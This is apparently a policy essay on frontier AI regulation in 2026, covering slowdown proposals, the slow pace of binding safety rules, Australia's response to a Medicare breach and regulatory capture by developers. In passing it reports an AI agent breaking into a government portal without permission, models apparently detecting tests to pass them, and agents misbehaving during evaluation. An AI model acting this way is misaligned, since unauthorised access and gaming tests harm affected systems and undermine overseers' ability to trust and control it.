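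The China objection is therefore weak against Anthropic's six-week delay and much stronger against a pause of several years. The measures with drawbacks small enough to accept without an agreement also provide the least extra time. An agreement with China could overcome this limit, but each side would need to verify what the other was training, and neither government has agreed to a slowdown.

A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a four-month delay could lead to many deaths. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that doctors and scientists would keep using existing models, and that a catastrophe could kill far more people than the delay. The strength of this reply depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much safety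 researchers could achieve in the extra time, and experts disagree widely about both.

Finally, companies that refuse to join could catch up while the others slow down. A voluntary agreement has no good way to prevent this, as the table of payoffs shows. Amodei wants governments to make his first step compulsory for every frontier company, and his later essay calls for a law that imposes a waiting period on all of them. These rules would cover American companies that stayed out of an agreement. Developers abroad would be harder to regulate, and Shengjia Zhao, an AI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warned that pacing "works only if it is done internationally".

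## Why agreeing on safety rules takes so long

A slowdown would also give rule-makers time to catch up with the models. Five of the cases so far give an idea of how much time they need. The numbers in brackets are months since the first demand or draft.

| Rules | Starting point | Agreed text | Legal force | First possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Open letter, March 2023 | July 2023 (4) | None | None |
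| EU code of practice | Start of drafting, September 2024 | July 2025 (9) | August 2025 (10), through the AI Act | August 2026 (22), through the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | SB 1047, February 2024 | September 2025 (20) | January 2026 (23) | January 2026 (23) |
| Illinois audits | Open letter, March 2023 | July 2026 (40) | 2028 (at least 57) | 2028 (at least 57) |
| White House accord | Zuckerberg's idea, September 2026 | September 2026 (about a week) | None | None |

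Where to start counting is partly a matter of judgement. Illinois legislators worked on their bill for only part of those 40 months. California's transparency rules took less than three months to pass, counting from July 2025, when Senator Wiener added them to SB 53. The wait between an agreed text and the first possible penalty, which doesn't depend on the starting point, was three months in California and nearly 13 in the EU, and will be at least 17 for the Illinois audits.

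Developers can release several models in that time. When the EU published its code in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus were among the most advanced models. By the time the AI Office could fine anyone, OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Mythos 5.2 by early November, which is roughly one release every two and a half months since June. At that rate, it would release about five models in the time between the code's publication and the first possible fines.

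### What the quick texts left out

The two fastest texts in the table have no legal force, and neither do the Dumfries House Principles, which took about three months. They were fast mostly because they bound no one. A company that could be fined wants to know exactly what would trigger the fine, and will argue over the wording for as long as it can.

Some binding measures have moved faster than some voluntary ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market with a single letter, because it could act under an existing statute. The voluntary standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is still in preparation months after Hassabis proposed it. Its founders have to decide who runs the tests, who may call themselves an auditor and what happens to a company that fails. The White House accord left those questions open, and its signatories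 then needed nine more weeks to agree on deadlines.

An agreement that avoids the disputed questions can still be useful to a government that needs to show it is responding. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) noted that the signing came as calls grew for tighter guardrails.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Some of the delay is political. Developers fear falling behind competitors if they hold back, antitrust law limits what they can agree on, Congress is deadlocked, and the federal government is fighting the states over who should regulate. But even without these problems, a government would have trouble knowing what rules to write.

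Officials who act early may write the wrong rule into law, but if they wait until they understand a danger well, it may already have caused harm. The International AI Safety Report calls this the evidence dilemma.

The EU's AI Act is an example of the first problem. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and built it around particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing. Legislators had to add the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. If they had passed the original draft quickly, the law would have largely missed the most important models.

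Australia had the second problem. In September 2024, the Minister for Industry and Science (2024) announced a consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The proposal came out of two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, and the consultation found existing laws inadequate. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reported that the government had dropped all ten guardrails, as business wanted. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the new plan relied on existing regulators, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute.

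Six months later, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. The government depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of the company's first disclosure inadequate, but considered OpenAI constructive after that.

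It is unclear whether the abandoned guardrails would have prevented the breach. The ADM+S Centre describes them as basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency in high-impact settings, which is quite different from controlling an AI agent that gets into a government website. But if Australia had made the guardrails law, it could have amended that law instead of having to start again.

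Uncertainty is a decent reason to delay technical standards, because a detailed list of required safeguards can be badly wrong. It is a poor reason to delay incident reporting, because a duty to report accidents does little harm if they turn out to be minor, and the reports provide the evidence that officials are waiting for.

### Tests that can't settle the question

No safety test is good enough to support a simple law that lets developers release any model that passes it. A model may pass only because the testers didn't try hard enough or because it detected that it was being tested, as some models show signs of doing.

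Even a fairly accurate test would cause arguments if it decided which models could go on sale. Suppose that 10 out of 200 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It would stop 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and one dangerous model would still reach the public. About two-thirds of the stopped models would be safe, and their developers would be right to complain. These figures are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, which makes it even harder to agree on a pass mark.

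Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), which tests AI models, told Prime Minister Burnham in a letter on 29 November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. The Straits Times also quotes the institute's judgement that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The letter is a good argument for having rules soon, but it gives legislators little help in deciding what test scores a model would need to count as safe.

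Many of the rules concern procedures, probably because legislators can agree on these without first agreeing on what counts as safe. An official can check whether a company has published a framework, given an evaluator access or reported an incident on time. In most of these schemes, the developer still has to decide later what counts as safe.

### Too few experts in government

Many governments now have an office for AI safety, but far fewer can check a developer's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the assessment for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information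 up to the end of August 2026, so it may underrate governments that do this work in secret. Several AI companies contributed to it.

Even the best-equipped governments are short of staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's institute with attracting strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies, but they warn against giving those people too many tasks. After the institute's own AI agents misbehaved during a test, it had to improve its security before it could resume most of its testing. Several of its teams worked on this with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which presumably left them less time for new models.

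Expert staff also need models to examine. In September, the White House asked developers to keep new models from the British testers, and the institute lost its early access for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

More money will help, though perhaps not quickly. Britain's latest budget set aside another £500 million, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), but frontier testing has to share it with cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Australian review suggests a quicker method, which is to exchange staff with AI companies and place officials inside them. That would teach officials a lot, but some might come back seeing the risks the way the companies do.

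A shortage of experts can delay safety rules, as it did in California's abandoned plan for outside audits. But a government that waits for enough experts before requiring audits may wait a long time, because few people will train as AI auditors before anyone has to hire them.

### Numbers that go out of date

Lawyers like numerical thresholds, such as the EU's 10²⁵ training operations or California's 10²⁶, because a company can tell whether it has crossed one.

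If the computing power used in a typical large training run grows fourfold each year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. California took about that long to get from SB 1047 to a signed law. So a computing-power threshold that covers only the largest models when legislators start debating it could cover quite ordinary ones by the time they finish.

The same threshold can also miss dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today will take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. That is half of California's threshold, so the law would not cover a new model with the same abilities.

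Qiao and colleagues avoid the problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, without a fixed threshold for computing power. This definition will stay current longer, but it is too vague for a law, because a company couldn't tell in advance whether its next model was covered and would have good reason to argue that it wasn't. The EU's approach is a reasonable compromise, because its threshold only creates a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. California's legislators made their threshold harder to correct by removing the attorney general's power to update the law's definitions.

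### What the Medicare breach changed

Australia already had a plan for AI legislation before the public learned of the breach. The Prime Minister promised national AI standards in a July 2026 press release, *AI in Australia's interests*. The law firm Gadens reported in *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* that a bill was due in early 2027 and that a new Office of AI would coordinate the work. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that the first priorities were large data centres and copyright.

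The breach was public by 24 September, when The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026) described it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Less than seven weeks later, on 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory duties for frontier developers and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government had also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

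Mills lists six duties. Developers of the most sophisticated models would have to:

- keep them secure during development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- submit to independent evaluation
- report significant incidents quickly
- publish their safety frameworks
- update their practices as standards change

The review itself asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, so Albanese's announcement was firmer than the advice he had received.

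Seven weeks is very fast for a government that had spent two and a half years on guardrails and then dropped them. The breach probably explains why the plan includes frontier safety. But the bill was already due in early 2027, so the breach added duties without bringing the date forward. Australia sped up its decision to regulate, but writing the rules is slower, and in late November there was still no bill text, threshold or figure for the penalties.

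It also matters that the new duties fall on a few companies, most of them foreign, whereas the 2024 guardrails would have affected businesses across the Australian economy, and those businesses objected.

Rules written after an accident tend to be designed around that accident. The Australian review found that the government's procedures worked well for deliberate cyberattacks but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind, so officials were slow to consider what it meant for policy. A reporting rule modelled on the Medicare breach could similarly miss an accident involving biology. To reduce this risk, the review calls for reports on AI safety in general, "including but not limited to" misaligned behaviour and agents that break into computer systems.

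Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI had apparently assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. He wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" under which people keep control of AI, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check the developers' work, and AI benefits the public. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait that long. His government says the AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

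Accidents can speed up rulemaking, but legal deadlines and copied definitions can do so with less harm. The EU's drafters missed their own deadline by ten weeks but still finished before the AI Act's duties began, because the law had already set that date. New York and Illinois saved time by copying California's definitions.

### Rules that can change without starting again

One remedy is to pass a short statute with the main duties and leave the details to a code that officials can update. The EU has done this, and Australia seems to be heading the same way, since Albanese said that his framework would not try to legislate for every eventuality. This approach deals fairly well with the evidence dilemma, because mistakes are much easier to correct in a code than in a statute. It isn't necessarily fast, since the EU spent nine months drafting its code. Updates should be quicker, but far fewer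 people follow them than follow a new law, so well-staffed companies would have an advantage each time.

Scheduled reviews force officials to reconsider a rule even when no accident has happened. How often reviews should happen depends on how fast the technology changes. At the pace of 2026, Anthropic alone would release about five new models between yearly reviews. The default when a review produces no decision matters just as much. If the rule expires, opponents can end it by stalling, but if it stays as it is, a bad threshold can last for years. A threshold that adjusts by a published formula unless officials decide otherwise would avoid both problems, though people would still have to agree on the formula.

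Legislators can also write duties that begin only when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. Qiao and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and keeping the ability to shut a system down or return to an earlier version. People can agree on these duties more easily while the danger is still distant, because nobody yet knows which company will have to meet them first, and no company will have to if the danger never comes.

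Company frameworks already work like this, but their main weakness is that a company can rewrite them when a threshold gets close. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause nine months before it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The idea should work better in law, because a company can't rewrite a statute. It would still depend on tests whose results are mostly inconclusive. Legislators could partly avoid this problem by also using triggers that anyone can observe, such as a loss of control over an agent or a developer's public statement that AI now does most of its research.

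Finally, governments can prepare rules before a crisis. They could decide now which agency receives an urgent report, what the report must contain and who may order a model offline, and then rehearse the process with developers. Qiao and colleagues found particularly clear gaps in emergency response and in joint exercises across borders. This preparation doesn't require agreement on what makes a model safe, and it costs much less than an audit system. It also helps governments make better use of the short period after an accident when politicians are willing to act. Albanese was able to announce his plan within weeks partly because his government had already promised legislation and set up an office to coordinate the design of the standards. He might have been able to go further if his government had kept working on the guardrails it set aside six months before the breach.

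## How much say developers should have in the rules

The White House accord took about a week partly because a developer's chief executive drafted it and his rivals only had to agree. Outside experts drafted the EU's code of practice, a state senator drafted California's SB 53, and officials drafted the American testing framework, so developers had to ask for changes to all three.

| Rules | First draft | Who could change it | Who approved it | Public saw drafts? | Who can punish a breach |
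|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its board, in consultation with the Trust | No | Anthropic |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | The companies that signed | No | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Thirteen independent experts | The same experts, after comments from developers and others | European Commission and member states | Yes | The Commission, for breaches of the AI Act |
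| California's SB 53 | Senator Wiener, with three advocacy groups as sponsors | State legislators | Legislature and governor | Yes | State attorney general |
| US testing framework, 2026 | Office of the National Cyber Director | White House officials, after edits from three developers | White House | No | Not public |
| White House accord, 2026 | Meta's Mark Zuckerberg | Nvidia's Jensen Huang and officials | President Trump and six companies | No | Nobody |

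No public authority can punish a breach of the two texts that developers drafted. Governments that lack the power or the will to bind companies tend to leave the drafting to them, so the absence of penalties doesn't prove that developers write unenforceable rules on purpose.

Developers can also shape rules they didn't draft. California's legislators wrote SB 53, but they dropped its requirement for outside audits after industry lobbying. They also built the law around safety frameworks, which Anthropic had introduced two years earlier.

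### The case for involving developers

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts. In AI, many of those experts work for the developers.

Companies also have to carry out the rules, so they can often tell when a requirement that sounds sensible works badly. Anthropic found this problem in its own rule on testing every three months, and an official who wrote the same rule might have taken years to notice. The legal scholar Reiss (2012) argues that industry involvement can reduce such problems and improve compliance, but says that evidence must determine when a close relationship between industry and regulators serves the public.

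There is little evidence so far from AI that developers comply better with rules they help write. Anthropic wrote its own promise to pause and later dropped it. Meta rejected the European code and signed the accord its chief executive had drafted, but this shows only that companies sign agreements they like, not that they follow them.

The argument that developers have relevant knowledge is stronger, but it supports consulting them rather than letting them decide. An engineer at OpenAI can estimate how often a monitor would miss an escaping AI agent. But the engineer has no special authority to decide whether one miss in a thousand is acceptable, because that is a judgement about other people's safety.

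### The theory of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. His example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a person. Few voters would study oil policy to save $25, but the oil companies had billions at stake and could offer politicians votes and money.

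Stigler also explained that an industry might prefer rules to cash because a subsidy would attract new companies seeking a share, whereas a licence or quota can keep them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. State weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s fitted his theory fairly well. They were looser where many farmers owned trucks and where railways carried freight over long distances, on which trucks competed less. These two factors and road quality explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. The theory did much worse in his test on occupational licensing, where more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. A commentary in ProMarket concludes that Stigler overclaimed but still considers his article a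 major contribution.

Later researchers widened the idea to include rules that are too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Under this definition, when developers persuaded the drafters of the EU code to weaken its rules on discrimination, that was capture only if the change left the public worse off.

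### What policy experts fear

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They asked interviewees what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to achieve it. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

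Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly matter compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs. Most interviewees did not believe companies had already captured American policy.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
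| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

One way to set the agenda is to offer a ready-made solution. One interviewee said that practices such as Anthropic's policy and the White House commitments "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". The later state laws support this view, though a company can also set the agenda with a good idea.

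Another tactic, according to a former congressional staffer, is to keep the argument on technical details. Companies can usually win those arguments because they have more data than their critics, while groups with a stake in the larger decision drop out of the discussion.

The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the laws on frontier models had passed, so they are better evidence of how influence works than of how much influence companies have. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 100 news articles from around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three AI summits, and found 249 examples of 27 patterns of capture. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. But a company that makes this argument may sometimes be right, and hasn't necessarily changed a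 rule, so the count mostly measures attempts at influence that journalists noticed.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Donations ranked low on the interviewees' list in early 2024 but would probably rank higher now, because AI companies and investors have since given large sums to super PACs. These political committees can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't give the money to candidates.

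The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (NOTUS, 2026). The industry's committees want a single national framework that overrides state rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules is compatible with its president's donations, since a federal law could replace stricter state laws.

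On the other side, Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs, favours safety rules. It received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that the safety groups had so far outspent their opponents by nearly $28 million to $22 million.

Both networks spent heavily on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran unsuccessfully for Congress. Of the $50.7 million they spent in the primaries, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing him, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

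The spending produced few clear victories. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, and that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. But election results can understate the spending's influence, because a legislator who has watched a network spend millions against Bores may decide not to write a similar bill, and nobody will record that decision.

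Stigler's theory only partly fits this spending. He expected an industry to pay for what it wants, but AI developers are financing much of the argument on both sides. That makes it less likely that one company's preferences will become law unopposed, but it doesn't help people who bear the risks and have no money to spend.

### Moves between policy work and companies

The Carnegie Endowment's study of how to carry out SB 53 discloses several job changes alongside its list of contributors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the study and co-led the expert group behind California's "trust but verify" approach, now works at Anthropic, which the law regulates. Dean Ball, who was on the study's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined California's emergency office, which receives developers' incident reports.

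None of this shows that a future employer influenced the text. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommend stronger evaluation of developers and better incident reporting, which a company trying to influence the text would be unlikely to want. Cuéllar also had a distinguished career before Anthropic hired him. The harder problem is that anyone who writes AI rules may later want a job at a company those rules cover, and could favor that company without any promise from it or contact with it.

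Interviewees in the study by Wei and colleagues disagreed about how much moves between government and AI companies already mattered. Some expected more of them once rules were in force, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote the rules and know how officials interpret them. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have benefited it.

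### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Critics of regulation often say that large developers welcome safety rules because small rivals can't afford them. This happens in other industries. The economist Sam Peltzman, who revised Stigler's theory, pointed out that established drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe far more easily than small innovators can. He also noted that American banking reforms in 2010 led many small banks to close, according to Conversable Economist (2022).

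If writing a safety framework and paying for an audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, 1% for one that earns $500 million, and 50% for a start-up that earns $10 million.

The start-up would be exempt from most of these duties under the laws passed so far. California requires a safety framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) predicts that the law will apply in practice to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The start-up would also fall below the proposed FRONTIER Act's thresholds for these duties. The EU code's safety chapter was meant for only a handful of companies.

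Large companies haven't behaved as if these rules protected them from competitors. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Google and Microsoft tried to loosen the European code, and Meta refused to sign it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic is the main exception, since it supported SB 53 and now wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. It may both fear the risks and expect to meet the rules more easily than its rivals.

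Even Stigler found that politics can favour small companies. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

So the accusation is weak against the published laws, at least while their thresholds stay current. It is more plausible where leading companies help write rules that smaller developers can't read, as with the American testing framework. It could also apply to the planned standards authority if its three founders decide which tests open models must pass.

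### Graduated enforcement

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments can work closely with companies without giving in to them, proposes that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only if a company resists. Its pyramid of penalties has frequent mild measures at the bottom and rare severe ones, such as loss of a licence, at the top. If the company resumes cooperating, regulators should return to milder treatment.

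A government can regulate a whole industry in steps. It first lets the industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them and the state punishes breaches that the company fails to deal with. The next step is conventional government regulation. The threat of stricter rules gives companies a reason to make the milder ones work.

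SB 53 resembles enforced self-regulation, except that no official has to approve a developer's framework.

The EU comes closest to following the pyramid. After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, its officials moved from voluntary disclosure to formal requests and then towards investigations. They could still impose fines or order a recall. The American government, by contrast, went almost straight to the top in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic's models off the market.

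Ayres and Braithwaite expect regulators with severe powers to need them less often. They cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. But the data couldn't show whether these agencies achieved their aims, so they may have held back because they were succeeding or because they were timid.

### How much sympathy is too much?

Cooperation works best when the same officials deal repeatedly with a few companies, but these conditions also make it easier for the companies to capture their regulators. Frontier AI is an extreme case because so few companies develop it, and regulators want to hire people who have worked for those companies.

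Ayres and Braithwaite use a version of the prisoner's dilemma to show that some sympathy for companies can be useful. In this made-up example, an official can be lenient or strict, and a company can comply or cheat. If the company complies, it and a lenient official each score 3, while a strict official scores 4 and the company 0. If the company cheats, a lenient official scores 0 and the company 4, while a strict official and the company each score 2.

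Now let the official give some weight, *w*, to the company's score:

official's new score = (1 − *w*) × own score + *w* × company's score

| Weight on the company's interests | If the company complies: lenient / strict | If the company cheats: lenient / strict | What the official does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 2 | Is strict with everyone |
| 0.3 | 3 / 2.8 | 1.2 / 2 | Is strict only with cheats |
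| 0.6 | 3 / 1.6 | 2.4 / 2 | Is lenient with everyone |

Companies have little reason to cooperate with an official who has no sympathy for them, but an official with too much sympathy lets them cheat. With these scores, the useful range of sympathy is between a quarter and a half. Nobody can measure an official's sympathies this precisely, so in practice someone else has to watch whether the official is too lenient.

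Ayres and Braithwaite want a public-interest group to do this. The group could see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute if the regulator did nothing. Several Australian states gave elected union representatives similar rights in workplace safety, including the right to accompany inspectors.

In AI, such a group could read the unredacted reports that developers send to the AI Office and challenge a decision to ignore a serious flaw. But the reports may describe how to defeat a model's safeguards, so only a few vetted people should see that material.

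Companies can capture a public-interest group too. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for its seat, but *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a review, finds that they underestimate the subtle influence of interest groups. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves call their case for giving public-interest groups seats "purely theoretical". Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is one reason to check who funds a group before giving it a seat.

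### Safeguards for joint drafting

The easiest safeguard is to publish drafts and comments so that outsiders can trace a change to whoever asked for it. Campaigners could do this with the European code only after they obtained confidential lobby papers. Drafters should publish companies' comments with each draft, removing only details that would help an attacker or expose real trade secrets.

A right to comment doesn't help much if only companies can afford to use it. Baxter cites evidence that industry dominates American rule-making in several important areas and many proceedings have no public-interest representative. Governments could pay for civil-society groups' staff and technical advisers. *Tripartism* (1991), an article version of Ayres and Braithwaite's argument, mentions one way to choose the groups, which is to give every citizen a voucher to assign to a group they trust.

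These groups need to join before the first draft is written, because that draft determines much of what people argue about later. They don't have to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s, Australia's federation of consumer groups could staff only about 50 standards committees at a time. It asked some other committees for drafts and minutes so that their members would know it might step in. More participants will still slow the work down, and Wei and colleagues call for research on ways to avoid this.

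Limits on moving from government to developers are harder to set, because a long ban on working for developers would discourage the experts governments need from taking public jobs. A narrower rule could stop former officials from lobbying their old office for a year or two, and require anyone who drafts rules to disclose job talks with a company the rules cover. Higher public salaries would also help.

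Finally, a public body should have the final say. The European Commission had it for the code, which gave developers a reason to accept provisions they disliked. But this authority does little good if officials can't judge what they are approving. California could test this on a small scale by having specialists approve each developer's framework before it takes effect. Developers would still draft their frameworks but would no longer decide whether they were good enough.
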